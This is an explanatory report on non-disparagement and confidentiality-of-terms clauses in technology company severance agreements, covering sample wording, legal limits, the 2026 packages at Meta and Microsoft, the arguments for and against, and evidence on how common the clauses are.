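# Non-disparagement and Confidentiality Terms in Technology Company Severance Agreements

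## What a severance agreement contains and what its silence clauses forbid

A severance agreement is a contract that an employer offers to a departing employee. The employer pays money that it does not otherwise owe, and the employee makes promises in return, chiefly a promise not to sue. Agreements at technology companies often add two promises of silence. A non-disparagement clause bars the signer from speaking ill of the company, and a confidentiality-of-terms clause bars the signer from revealing what the agreement contains. Lawyers have long treated both as routine, but they became a subject of public debate in 2024, when the exit terms of two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, became known. Much of that debate was about whether those terms differed from what any technology company asks of the people it lays off. Whether a clause is common, whether it is lawful, whether it is ever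 enforced, and whether a company is justified in asking for it are separate questions.

### The offer and the contract

Most American employees work "at will", which means that either side can end the job at any time, according to a checklist for employers by the law firm DLA Piper. No general federal law requires employers to pay severance when they end a job. The Department of Labor's *Severance Pay* says that the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, does not require it and that it is a matter for agreement between the two sides. Some states require payments to certain workers, but otherwise severance is something the employer offers.

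Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* described how layoffs usually went in early 2023, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were cutting a total of about 40,000 jobs. The employer usually presents the severance terms in the meeting where it announces the layoff, and it wants a signature before it pays. Senior executives often negotiate severance when they join, but other employees typically first see the agreement when they are laid off.

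The fullest official description of a severance agreement is *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, a guide by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Its sample agreement is a plain letter whose numbered paragraphs cover the date the job ends, a number of weeks of severance pay on top of unused vacation pay, and a general release of claims. Real letters usually also cover benefits, references and the return of company property.

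The release of claims is the part of the agreement with the most obvious value to the company. In it, the employee promises not to sue over the job or its ending. The EEOC's sample release covers every claim the employee has or may have up to the date of the agreement, and it names the main discrimination statutes. A release cannot cover claims about things that have not happened yet. It is binding only if the employer gives consideration, which means something of value to which the employee had no prior right, such as extra weeks of salary. Vacation pay the employee has already earned does not count. Promises of silence are common in severance agreements because they also require consideration, which the company is already providing in exchange for the release.

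A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to make negative statements about the company, and usually about its products, finances and managers too. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, reports that courts have read "disparaging" to mean "anything that detracts or discredits". Defamation is much narrower. It is the civil wrong of publishing a false statement of fact about someone, so truth is a complete defence and opinions do not count. Calling a colleague a bad manager, as a matter of opinion, is therefore not defamation, but it may still break a non-disparagement clause. Natalie Groot, who also represents employers, drew this contrast in *Practical Policies* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Mintz. She wants her clauses to be broad enough to cover both facts and opinions.

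A true statement can breach a non-disparagement clause. In a Georgia case that Ogletree Deakins recounts, several former employees had accurately told others that their old employer was under investigation for insurance fraud and other crimes. The state's Court of Appeals upheld a judgment against them because they had signed a settlement that barred "disparaging or defamatory remarks".

People often call all of these documents "NDAs", which causes confusion. A nondisclosure agreement is a promise to keep the company's confidential information secret. Technology workers usually sign one when they are hired, along with a document that assigns inventions to the employer, and it still binds them if they later refuse severance. An NDA covers secret information regardless of tone, so an engineer who publicly praises an unreleased product breaks it. Calling the managers fools is disparagement,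 but it doesn't break an NDA because it reveals no secret.

The confidentiality-of-terms clause is a promise not to reveal what the severance agreement contains, and sometimes not to reveal that it exists. It covers the amount and the conditions, including the non-disparagement clause.

### A law firm's standard letter

How much a clause forbids depends on its wording. In 2024, the person who ran a startup published online two clauses from the default severance letter that a leading Silicon Valley law firm had given the company.

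The letter's non-disparagement clause covers "false, disparaging or derogatory statements". The terms are joined by "or", so a true statement that discredits the company is a breach. The clause protects the company, its directors, officers, employees, agents and representatives, and its business affairs and financial condition. It therefore covers remarks about a middle manager as well as remarks about the chief executive. The clause has no end date and no written exceptions, and the company makes no matching promise in it.

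The clause forbids such statements only when they are made to media outlets, industry groups, financial institutions, or the company's current or former employees, consultants, clients and customers. It does not list spouses, prospective employers, courts or government agencies. If the company sells to the general public, though, "customers" may include nearly everybody.

The D.C. Circuit's *Wright v. Eugene & Agnes E. Meyer Foundation* (2023) involved a similar clause in an agreement between a Washington non-profit and its former vice-president, Terri Wright. Mintz's *Caveat Employer* (2023) quotes the clause in full. Much of its wording matches the startup letter's, including the references to media outlets, industry groups and financial institutions. But Wright's clause gave these only as examples and covered statements to "any person or entity", so it would bar even a complaint to a relative,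 which the startup letter's would not. It also had a carve-out, or stated exception, for truthful disclosures to government bodies and in litigation or arbitration. Wright also promised that she had made no such statements in the past. In The Muse's *Should You Sign a Non-Disparagement Clause?*, the employment lawyer Michael Elkins advised workers to refuse such a promise, since by the time of signing an employee may already have complained to fifteen people.

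The startup letter's confidentiality clause covers the letter's "terms and contents" and the negotiations that led to it. The signer and the signer's "agents and representatives" may not disclose these to anyone unless federal or state law requires it or the company agrees in writing. The clause does not mention lawyers or tax advisers, whom the law firm McLane Middleton lists among the people that exceptions may cover. It too has no end date, but a commenter quoted a two-year version under a discussion of severance terms at the payments company Wave, published by Ruby, a writer on the online forum LessWrong.

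As worded, this clause does not forbid the signer from revealing that the letter exists, but in practice the signer can say little about it without disclosing its terms. A signer who tells a friend "I can't talk about that, I signed something" comes close to disclosing a term, and one who mentions the non-disparagement clause has disclosed one.

### Five cases

Suppose a former employee posts a critical but accurate review on Glassdoor, a site where workers rate employers. The company has no defamation claim because the review is true, and the review violates the NDA only if it reveals confidential information. Under the startup letter, however, the post is probably a breach. The letter does not list the general public as an audience, but customers and former colleagues read such sites, and the company would argue that a public post is a statement to them. Under Wright's wording, the breach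 would be much harder to dispute.

A former employee can answer a job interviewer's "Why did you leave?" with "The company closed my team," a neutral fact that disparages nobody. "My manager couldn't plan" is disparaging, but under the startup letter it is a breach only if the interviewer belongs to one of the listed groups, such as clients or former employees of the company, which is plausible in Silicon Valley. An any-person clause covers the answer whoever the interviewer is. Follow-up questions are harder, because someone who has signed both non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses and has nothing good to say can neither criticize the company nor explain why they won't. Neither clause requires them to praise the company, so they can still decline to discuss it and let the interviewer draw conclusions.

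Telling customers or journalists that a product is unsafe breaches the wording of the startup letter even if the warning is true, because both groups are on the letter's list and the warning discredits the business. If the warning rests on internal test results, it probably breaks the NDA as well, and the company would still have that claim if it waived the non-disparagement clause. Fortune reported that knowledge of something illegal usually falls outside a non-disparagement clause, but a product can be dangerous without breaking any law, and the startup letter has no exception for safety.

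The same warning is much better protected when it goes to a regulator. Agencies are not on the letter's list, and even an any-person clause gives way in official proceedings. Mintz (2015) told employers that the duty to testify truthfully overrides a private contract, even one without a carve-out. The EEOC goes further on discrimination charges. A person who has signed a full release can still file one, any term to the contrary is unenforceable, and the employer cannot demand its severance pay back first. The confidentiality clause leaves some doubt, however, because its exception covers disclosures that the law requires, and no law requires a worker to volunteer the letter to an agency. The clause's opening words, "to the extent permitted by law", probably allow that disclosure, but a worker reading them without legal advice could hardly be sure.

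An employee who tells a former colleague the size of the severance payment plainly breaches the confidentiality clause, though federal labour law may protect discussion of pay. The disclosure does not violate the non-disparagement clause or defamation law, because it does not harm the company's reputation.

### The companies' reasons and the workers' objections

A company cannot predict which dismissed employees will criticize it publicly, and some have a partial or distorted idea of why they lost the job. Lincoln Quirk, a co-founder of Wave, defended his company's clauses on similar grounds in a comment that Ruby reproduced. He said that Wave's severance was fairly generous, that people usually preferred to sign, and that he thought the clause had prevented unfair criticism in a few cases. The attorney Shen (2024), in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the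 story*, objected that such clauses also keep people from speaking truthfully about festering problems. When an employee brings in a lot of money, insiders may tolerate conduct that outsiders might judge quite differently. Shen noted that a company can already use defamation law against anyone who simply lies.

Shen is right about lies, but defamation law does little about slanted or mistaken accounts, since a lopsided opinion is not a false statement of fact. Quirk probably had such accounts in mind. Still, a non-disparagement clause covers fair complaints as well as unfair ones, and the company chooses which to pursue.

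Ruby's own objection is that the clauses affect people who never signed anything. Job seekers and others judge a company by what its former staff say about it, and the clauses keep them from hearing the criticism. Another participant in the discussion replied that if 99 out of 100 startups use the clause, the one that drops it exposes itself to criticism that its rivals have paid to avoid. That seems a better argument for a rule binding all companies than for the clause.

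Companies also argue that they cannot respond to criticism. When a dismissed engineer tells a one-sided story, the company's version may involve confidential facts about other employees, and telling it invites a lawsuit. The release does not remove that risk, because it covers only claims that arose by the date of signing, and a later statement could give rise to a new one. Workers think the imbalance favors companies. A bad reference over the telephone can lose someone a job without that person ever learning why, as Shen pointed out, and the colleagues who know about it have every reason not to provide proof. If neither side has promised silence, the former employee can at least say what happened.

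Severance differs from case to case, and a company uses the confidentiality clause to keep one person's payment from becoming the next person's opening demand. The next person can object that this forces them to negotiate without knowing what others received. The company's reason also covers only the money, and does not justify hiding a former employee's promise not to criticise the company. A commenter on the Wave discussion distinguished a ban on speaking from a ban on mentioning the ban. The second is much harder to defend, because listeners who do not know that someone has signed will take that person's silence for contentment instead of discounting it.

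Defenders of these clauses can argue that employees consent to them, since the severance money is extra and anyone who would rather talk is free to refuse it. That argument is fair for a well-paid engineer with savings but weaker for someone who needs the payment for rent, and the courts offer that person little help. The EEOC describes a woman who signed a waiver for ten weeks' pay and later argued that she had effectively had no choice, because she was the guardian of her grandchildren and the household relied on her earnings. A court rejected her argument that this amounted to duress.

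### Mutual clauses, carve-outs and remedies

A worker who dislikes the imbalance can ask for a mutual clause, which binds the company as well. In The Muse's guide, Mary Cheddie of the Society for Human Resource Management recommended asking for one, though employment lawyer Alex Granovsky found that employers seldom agree. Groot said in the Mintz podcast that employers resist because a company speaks through its staff. If "the company" promises not to disparage someone, an intern who has never heard of the agreement can break that promise with a remark in a bar. Groot prefers that the company promise only to instruct a few named people in writing not to disparage the former employee. The company then keeps its promise even if one of them disobeys. Demanding a mutual clause is still worth trying, because Ogletree Deakins expects that many employers will respond by dropping non-disparagement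 from the agreement altogether.

Wright's agreement required the foundation to tell the officers and staff who knew of the agreement not to disparage her, and she sued after its chief executive allegedly disparaged her. The trial court dismissed the claim, reasoning that the foundation only had to give the instruction. The D.C. Circuit, over one judge's dissent, found the clause ambiguous because its heading was "Mutual Non-Disparagement" and the word "likewise" joined its two halves. The majority also thought it would make little sense for the person who had fired Wright and signed the contract to remain free to disparage her. Mintz advised employers to put the company's promise in a separate paragraph and not to call it mutual.

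Some employers promise more. The law firm Clark Hill discusses a prosecutor's office that promised its officials, managers and employees would not "at any time" disparage a departing attorney. Several years later, he applied for a job as a public defender and then went to court.

Carve-outs from these clauses also vary. McLane Middleton recommends exceptions for truthful testimony, truthful communication with any government agency, and enforcement of the agreement itself. A sample on Global Nerdy, a technology worker's blog, protects truthful statements only when the law requires them, which is narrower because most people who approach an agency do so by choice. Even a carve-out that only restates the law is useful, because people who might need the right will see it in the agreement.

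The consequences of a breach depend on the contract. Some agreements let the company reclaim all or part of the severance pay; the startup letter makes secrecy "a condition for payment". Otherwise the company has to sue and prove a loss, and it is very hard to show how one angry post affected sales. Groot knew of only two recent awards for disparagement in Massachusetts, one of around $10,000 and one nearer $100,000. Some agreements therefore fix a sum in advance for each violation, which lawyers call liquidated damages. Posting the same complaint on three social networks then costs three times that sum, though a court may refuse to enforce a figure so high that it amounts to a penalty. A company can also seek an injunction, a court order to stop speaking, but Groot thought a court unlikely to grant one without proof that the person was going to speak.

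The threat of a lawsuit has an effect even when no one sues. Steinhorn and Scorah (2023), whose company Lioness helps workers take their stories to the press, found that signed clauses significantly deter workers from talking honestly with journalists, although employers do not commonly sue over anonymous or group accounts.

A worker who refuses to sign an ordinary severance agreement gives up the severance pay. Vested equity, meaning shares or similar units that the employee has already earned under the grant's schedule, is separate, and at a successful private company it can be worth far more than any severance. Its holders often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can turn the equity into cash. A private company that can keep a former employee from selling therefore has leverage over that person that doesn't depend on severance pay.

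## How severance pay depends on signing

When a technology company lays people off, it owes them some money whether or not they sign anything. They have a right to wages through their last day, and they ordinarily keep stock that has vested by then. Some states, including California, treat unused vacation as wages that the employer must pay out. For large layoffs, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires 60 days' notice. California's version covers companies with 75 or more employees, according to Financial Samurai's *Grading Meta's Severance Package Offer*, a post on a personal-finance blog. A company that wants people off its systems the day they are told can keep them on the payroll for those 60 days.

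Meta made severance depend on signing when it began cutting nearly 8,000 jobs on 20 May 2026. Its email to laid-off employees, which NDTV published in full, stated, "You must sign your Separation Agreement to receive your severance payout." Meta cut off their access that morning but kept them on full salary and benefits through a "non-working notice period". Until their termination date, they also accrued vacation, which Meta would pay out in the final paycheck, and kept any stock that vested. The email stated no condition for any of this, or for three months of help from a job-search firm.

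Meta's severance offer consisted of cash and 18 months of health insurance premiums under COBRA, the federal law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan. The premiums almost certainly depend on signing too, because the email lists them as part of the offer. Someone who refuses to sign can still keep the insurance but has to pay the premiums.

Some companies include stock in severance. Unvested shares normally lapse when a job ends, but Tilo (2026) reported in *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* that Microsoft lets most laid-off employees keep vesting for another six or 12 months. Microsoft would not otherwise owe those shares, so it can make them conditional on signing too.

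### Why the money has to be new

A promise of silence, like a release of claims, needs consideration, which means the company must offer something it does not already owe. If a company tells a departing engineer that she will get her last paycheck only if she promises never to criticize it, a court would probably refuse to enforce the promise, and withholding the wages could also violate wage laws. Pay for a legally required notice period and stock that has already vested are a weak basis for a promise for the same reason.

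The same severance payment can serve as legal consideration for the release of claims and for the non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Courts rarely ask whether the amount is fair, so a company can add a non-disparagement clause for almost no extra money, and the worker cannot tell how much of the payment is for accepting it.

An executive whose employment contract unconditionally guarantees six months' pay on dismissal already has a right to that money, so the company must offer something more in exchange for a new promise. Ordinary staff rarely have such a contract, but the company may have announced severance in advance. In a memo of 23 April 2026, reproduced in Business Today's *Letting go of meaningful contributors* (2026), Meta told employees that it "will support those who are laid off with a generous severance package". Meta gave the formula but did not mention a signature.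 *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo to NPR. The memo probably did not create a debt, since Meta also wrote that details would follow. Still, people had almost four weeks to plan around the money before Meta set out the condition in its email of 20 May.

### What the large companies offer

Companies announce the size of layoffs more often than the severance terms. Of the 50 company messages covered in Everything-PR News' *Layoff Announcements* (2026), 48 gave a number for the cuts, but only 25 gave a figure for severance pay. Much of what the public knows about unannounced terms comes from leaks and news reports. Tilo gives severance formulas for Microsoft and Salesforce. Lin's *A master-class in how to handle layoffs* (2026) gives them for Oracle and the design company Canva, and The American Bazaar gives them for Amazon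 and the payments company Block.

| Company | Formula | After five years | Does the total include notice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 16 weeks, plus 2 per completed year | 26 weeks | Yes |
| Microsoft, levels up to 64 | 1 week per six months, up to 39 weeks | 10 weeks | Not stated |
| Microsoft, levels 65 to 67 | 2 weeks per six months, up to 39 weeks | 20 weeks | Not stated |
| Oracle | 4 weeks for the first year, plus 1 per later year, up to 26 weeks | 8 weeks | Not stated |
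| Salesforce | 9 to 30 weeks | 9 to 30 weeks | Not stated |
| Amazon | Three months' full pay, plus a separate severance package | More than 13 weeks | Apparently not |
| Block | 20 weeks, plus 1 per year | 25 weeks | Not stated |
| Canva | At least six months | At least 26 weeks | Yes, with other legal entitlements |

Most of these offers are well above the industry average, which the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas put at 11.2 weeks in 2024, according to Lin. The caps affect only employees with long service. A Microsoft employee at levels 65 to 67 reaches the 39-week cap after almost ten years, while a more junior one needs 19 and a half years. At Oracle, reaching the cap takes 23 years. Meta's published formula has no cap and exceeds Microsoft's after 12 years.

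How a company treats notice pay makes a much bigger difference. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a formula in January 2023 that looks the same as Meta's, with 16 weeks of pay plus two for each additional year. But Google paid that on top of at least 60 days' notice, whereas Meta subtracts the notice from the total. Packages with the same formula can therefore differ by about two months' salary.

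Microsoft's terms are less clear. Tilo reports that people stay on the payroll at base pay for at least 60 days, but does not specify whether those days count toward the formula. If they do, a junior engineer with five years' service would gain only about ten days' pay by signing, along with the health cover and the extra vesting. If the 60 days are additional, the same engineer would gain ten weeks' pay. Microsoft's earlier practice suggests the second reading, since The American Bazaar reports that in 2023 the company gave 60 days' notice along with severance. The terms now extend well beyond layoffs. *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company offered about 60,000 employees a voluntary exit on its standard severance terms.

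### A worked example

For a Meta employee with five years' service and a $200,000 salary, severance comes to 26 weeks' pay (16 weeks plus 10), or $100,000. IBTimes UK's *Meta Severance Revealed* uses the same 26-week example, without subtracting the notice period.

*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that Meta sent its emails on 20 May and that the first separations were due on 22 July. The employee receives salary for those nine weeks of notice, about $34,600, whether or not they sign. Only the other 17 weeks of pay, about $65,400, depend on signing.

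Health cover can nearly double the value of signing. Financial Samurai reports that its writer pays roughly $3,000 a month to insure a family. At that rate, 18 months of premiums would be worth $54,000 and would raise the total from about $65,000 to about $119,000. This is close to an upper limit, because a single person's premiums are lower, and someone who finds a job with insurance after four months would save only about $12,000 even at the family rate.

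The $65,400 in cash that depends on signing is about a third of this employee's yearly salary, but engineers at large technology companies usually receive much of their pay in stock, which Meta's formula doesn't count. If this employee also receives $200,000 a year in stock, the $65,400 is about 16 percent of a year's total pay, and the full $100,000 is 25 percent.

With nine weeks' notice, the part of Meta's package that depends on signing is seven weeks' pay plus two weeks for every completed year. Someone who has not finished a first year would lose seven of 16 weeks by refusing to sign, and someone with ten years would lose 27 of 36. Long-serving employees, who are likely to know the most about the company, therefore forfeit the most pay if they keep their right to criticize it.

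### How long workers have to decide

Under federal law, an employer that wants a valid release of age-discrimination claims from a worker aged 40 or over must allow 21 days to consider the agreement, or 45 days in a group layoff. The worker has seven days after signing to revoke it. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, advises people to use the whole review period. Konkel (2025) notes in *The New York State Legislative Push for Minimum Review Periods* that a worker can sign early but cannot waive the seven-day revocation period.

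Microsoft's spring 2026 retirement offer, for example, was open to employees at level 67 and below whose age and years of service added up to at least 70, so nearly all of those eligible were over 40. Microsoft planned to share the details on 7 May. According to Avier Advisors' *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Program* (2026), employees had until 22 June to sign the agreement and release, and until 29 June to change their minds. That gave them 46 days to consider the offer and seven to revoke, just over the federal minimum for a group.

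The federal periods protect only older workers, and many technology company employees are in their twenties and thirties. Federal law sets no minimum for them, so a company can choose a much shorter deadline, such as the seven days that OpenAI used. An employer laying off people of all ages may still find it simpler to send everyone the same letter with the longer period.

New York State Senate's *No Severance Ultimatums Act* (2025), which may soon become law, would give every worker who receives a severance agreement with a release at least 21 calendar days to consider it and seven to revoke it. The employer would also have to tell the worker about the right to consult a lawyer. Workers could still sign early, but the employer could not pressure them to do so by threatening to shorten the period or by offering different terms for a quick signature. The bill would extend to ordinary layoffs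 the same 21- and seven-day periods that New York already requires when an employer settles certain discrimination, harassment or retaliation claims, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Legislature Passes "No Severance Ultimatums Act"* (2026).

An agreement that broke these rules would be void, including its confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The bill does not specify whether the worker would then have to return the money. It also does not restrict what severance agreements can contain, so a company that waits three weeks could still ask for a non-disparagement clause with no end date, subject to other laws.

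Both chambers passed the bill in June 2026, and it would take effect as soon as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026) listed it as still awaiting her signature on 2 November. Littler's *New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements* (2026) projected that the bill would reach the governor before the end of the year. Hochul did sign a related law, in force since 8 November, which entitles current and former employees to a copy of their personnel record within five business days of a written request. Someone with a 21-day deadline to sign a severance agreement therefore has time to read their performance reviews before giving up the right to sue over them.

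### Whether signing is a free choice

Defenders of these agreements describe them as a free exchange, arguing that severance is the company's money to keep or spend as it likes. That is broadly right once notice pay is excluded, but it is not true of all of Meta's 26 weeks, because the company must pay for much of the notice period anyway.

The argument also depends on refusal leaving the worker no worse off than if the company had offered nothing. If refusal took away something the worker already had, the agreement would be a threat rather than an offer. Someone who turns down Meta's agreement keeps the notice pay, the vacation pay and the vested stock. Critics reply that this comparison starts too late, because the company created the worker's need for severance by ending their salary and health cover. That description is fair, but the worker would have the same need if Meta had laid them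 off without offering severance. The premise does fail if a company puts at risk something already earned, such as vested equity, because a worker who refuses then loses their own property.

A free exchange also requires the worker to know what they are giving up. Review periods, lawyers and courts can help with this. After Twitter's layoffs in late 2022, a judge ruled that the company had to disclose pending lawsuits by other former employees in its severance agreements, according to Fortune's *Thousands of former Twitter employees to receive severance agreements* (2023). Workers need to know about such lawsuits to judge what a release of their own claims is worth. A promise of silence is harder to value, because it covers things the worker may only later want to say. For example, an engineer may sign readily and learn two years later that a product they worked on has hurt people.

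Defenders' claim that signing proves workers preferred the money to the freedom to speak is least convincing for people who need the payment for rent. Losing health cover adds to the pressure, since a family may face $3,000 a month for insurance just as the salary stops. A recruiter on $70,000 with one year's service would receive about $12,000 in cash for signing Meta's agreement.

Visa rules add another pressure to sign. Workers on an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled staff, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Signing does not lengthen that period. Paid notice helps more because it delays the end of employment, which is generally when the 60 days start. But a family that might have to move abroad in two months needs cash and has little time to negotiate a clause.

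Workers can try to negotiate. Financial Samurai urges Meta employees to ask for three weeks per year of service instead of two and calls the published package "a starting point, not a ceiling". The same post advertises the writer's book and paid consultations on the subject. In Colvin's *Severance agreements just became more favorable to workers* (2023), the employment lawyer Nicholas Woodfield thought an employee with a legal objection to an agreement might get a bit more money but would have to be skillful and comfortable with risk. An individual employee has little leverage when the same published formula covers 8,000 people.

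Microsoft's retirement offer comes closest to a free exchange, because people who turned it down kept their jobs. Tilo reports that more than 30 percent of eligible employees took part, so a majority may well have declined. But they were also deciding whether to leave, so their refusals are weak evidence of how they viewed the non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. After a layoff, people lose their jobs whether or not they sign, and almost all of them sign, including 96 percent after Meta's 2022 layoffs. A rate that high is equally consistent with a generous deal and a lack of alternatives.

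An employee's signature on a severance agreement is weak evidence that they accept the non-disparagement clause, because they cannot take the severance pay without it. Given the choice, many would probably sell the right to sue over a layoff they don't plan to contest but keep the right to talk about it. A company could test this by offering severance for the release of legal claims alone and a separate sum for the non-disparagement clause, then counting how many people took the second payment.

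## How common the clauses are at technology companies and startups

People who defend non-disparagement and confidentiality-of-terms clauses often call them routine. That can mean that most templates (the standard drafts that lawyers or investors give companies) contain them, that most companies use them, or that most people who leave a company have signed them. These three shares could differ widely. For example, if every template had both clauses and everyone offered severance signed, but seven in ten departing employees resigned and received no severance, only three in ten would have signed the clauses.

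Severance agreements are private, so nobody can simply look up how common these clauses are. Thomas noted in *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants* that contracts for most employees are not publicly available, which leaves researchers to speculate about the restrictions in them. Listed companies have to disclose severance policies for their top executives, but *Six Trends in Severance and Change in Control Practices*, Radford's report on a survey of technology companies, describes practices below that level as "much less known". Confidentiality-of-terms clauses also hinder research, because a signer who describes the agreement to a researcher breaches it.

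### From the dot-com crash to Twitter

Technology companies already used non-disparagement clauses when the dot-com bubble burst. Hicks (2001), in *Ex-Workers Paid to Zip Lips*, described a marketing director at a Denver startup who had decided to leave because she disagreed with how its executives ran it. The company offered her two more weeks' pay if she promised to say nothing negative about it. She had no plans to attack the company, but she worried that someone might treat a careless remark as disparagement. "I have to put bread on the table," she said. Hicks hinted that the director signed, noting that she would tell her story only anonymously.

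Severance usually goes to people a company dismisses, but the employee was leaving by choice. Laura Brown, a New York lawyer, told Hicks that companies used the clauses in individual resignations as well as mass layoffs, and that the clauses were more common than most people thought. Brent Longnecker, a human resources consultant, did not think IT staff were a main target yet, but he expected them to become one because they changed jobs often and knew which projects were failing.

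Amazon laid off 1,300 people in January 2001 and put a non-disparagement clause in their severance agreement. Jeremy Puma, a laid-off customer service employee, said people would get 12 weeks' pay if they signed and two if they refused. Some of his colleagues, who had already been trying to organise a union with the Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, took the clause to the press and urged employees to email executives about it. Within days, Amazon told people they could cross it out. This quick retreat suggests that Amazon cared much less about the clause than about the release of claims. The protest also worked because people complained before signing.

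Lawyers quoted in The Star's *How Silicon Valley silences sexual harassment victims* (2017) said that Bay Area companies were adding non-disparagement clauses to their standard NDAs and using them to silence employees who had experienced harassment. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) reports that Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thought the combination was becoming more common. When Twitter cut its staff in late 2022, it offered many people one month's pay. In return, according to Parker Poe's *Amid Twitter Severance Controversy, Practical Tips on Release Agreements*, they had to give up their claims, accept strict non-disparagement and confidentiality terms, and promise extensive cooperation after they left.

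None of these sources counts how many agreements contain the clauses, so Lobel's impression of a rising trend is hard to test. The longest series of figures covers releases of legal claims. *Severance Best Practices Lessen Litigation Risk* (Miller, 2009) reported that 93 percent of US companies required a release in exchange for severance in 2008, up from 76 percent in 2001. The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) reported a figure of 92 percent from the 2017 edition of the same survey. Releases therefore became nearly universal during the 2000s, but the figures do not show how many companies also required non-disparagement or confidentiality.

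### What the templates contain

The strongest evidence that the clauses are routine comes from templates. The person who published the startup letter's clauses in 2024 had received two severance templates, one from the law firm and one from the human resources staff of a leading Silicon Valley investor. Both contained a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality-of-terms clause, as did the top three results of a web search for a severance template. WorldatWork's *Provide a Smooth Transition with Better Severance Packages in 2023*, written for people who manage pay and benefits, calls some form of non-disparagement agreement "a standard with severance packages".

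In the online discussion of Wave's severance terms, one participant passed on advice from a private forum run by Y Combinator, which invests in startups. A forum member had written that the major Silicon Valley law firms usually include a non-disparagement clause in their severance template but not in the confidentiality and inventions agreement that people sign when they join. The member thought a clause in the joining documents would be a warning sign. This account is second-hand, but it fits the other templates, and it suggests that startups consider it normal to pay departing employees for the promise but not to require it of new ones.

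Hundreds of startups can end up using one law firm's template, so a few templates are stronger evidence that a clause is common than their number suggests. They are weaker evidence that the companies wanted the clause. Several people in the Wave discussion thought Wave's founders had probably never considered the clause and had used what their lawyers supplied. One said that a chief executive has too many other decisions to make to spend time on the wording of severance agreements.

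Research on other contract terms suggests that companies copy clauses without much thought. *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021) uses a 2017 survey of American workers by Payscale, a company that sells salary data. In the three states that did not enforce non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor, 23.2 percent of workers had signed one, nearly the same as the 24.3 percent in the rest of the country. Some employers in those three states may instead have hoped that workers would not know the law.

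The claim, sometimes repeated online, that 70 to 80 percent of startups use a non-disparagement clause comes from a chatbot. The person who published the startup letter got the estimate by asking Claude, which is made by Anthropic, the company whose exit terms were then under discussion. Claude's estimate for the confidentiality-of-terms clause was 80 to 90 percent. In the Wave discussion, someone predicted that about 75 percent of Y Combinator companies with more than 1,000 employees had similar templates. The 70 to 80 percent and 75 percent figures are close, but both are guesses, and companies with more than 1,000 employees are not typical startups.

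### What companies' own agreements show

Business Insider came closest to checking which terms technology companies use. In 2021, its reporter Drange collected 36 agreements from technology workers, whose employers ranged from Facebook, Google and Apple to small startups. Every severance agreement among them contained both a nondisclosure clause and a non-disparagement clause. Business Insider also asked 50 companies for their severance templates, but none supplied one.

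*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes one of the non-disparagement clauses that Drange collected. The signer promises never to "take any actions or make any statements" that disparage or defame the reputation of the company, its affiliates, or any of their directors, officers or employees. This clause is broader than the startup letter's because it has no list of audiences, so it covers remarks to anyone, and because it covers conduct as well as words. A former employee who joined a silent protest outside the company's offices might breach it.

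The "every one" result rests on fewer than 36 documents, because the collection also included agreements that people had signed on joining a company, as Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* notes. If Drange had drawn ten severance agreements at random, all ten would still have the clause about one time in twenty even if only 74 percent of all such agreements had it. With 20 agreements, the corresponding share would be 86 percent.

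Drange's sample was not random either, because workers chose to share their documents with a reporter who was investigating secrecy. People whose agreements contained no such clause had little reason to come forward, but those under the strictest terms may have been too frightened to do so. The first effect is probably larger, so the review may overstate how common the clauses are. The 50 companies' refusal to supply a template is weak evidence that the clauses are common. A company without a non-disparagement clause could have gained some good publicity by sending its template, though many companies refuse such requests out of habit.

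The review also provides limited evidence about confidentiality of terms, because a nondisclosure clause in a severance agreement may cover only trade secrets. The evidence that companies keep the terms secret comes mainly from templates, Twitter's layoffs and people who work with these agreements. Fortune (2023), for example, described the confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses as the "two standard provisions" of severance agreements.

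Amy Spurling, who had worked in human resources for more than two decades, went further in an earlier Fortune article. "I've never seen a release agreement that didn't include it," she said of the non-disparagement clause. Her experience is only one career, but she is better placed to judge how common the clause is than most employment lawyers, who mainly see departures that have gone wrong. She advised laid-off workers below management level to sign and take the money unless the agreement contained something alarming, and people who do that never meet a lawyer.

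### What surveys have measured

No one appears to have published a representative survey of whether technology companies' severance agreements contain a non-disparagement clause. Two studies come close. The outplacement firm Lee Hecht Harrison asked human resources leaders which covenants, or contractual promises, their organisations used (*Severance & Separation Benefits Benchmark Study*, 2020). Kalfen examined the contracts of chief executives at large American companies in the S&P 500 (*2026 Study of CEO Employment Agreements*, 2026). The other figures in the table measure related things, though people sometimes cite them as conclusive evidence of how common the clauses are.

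| Source | Data from | Sample | What it measured | Result | Technology separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Hecht Harrison | 2020 | 685 US human resources leaders | Organisations using non-disparagement covenants | 31% | No |
| Lee Hecht Harrison | 2020 | The same 685 | Organisations using confidentiality covenants | 82% | No |
| Kalfen | 2026 | 95 chief executives' employment agreements | Agreements with a non-disparagement clause | 63% | No |
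| Balasubramanian and colleagues | 2017 | 33,637 US workers | Workers with an NDA | 57% | 72.8% in computer and mathematical jobs |
| Radford | 2017 | 179 US technology companies | Companies with a severance policy for employees dismissed without cause | 75% | All technology |

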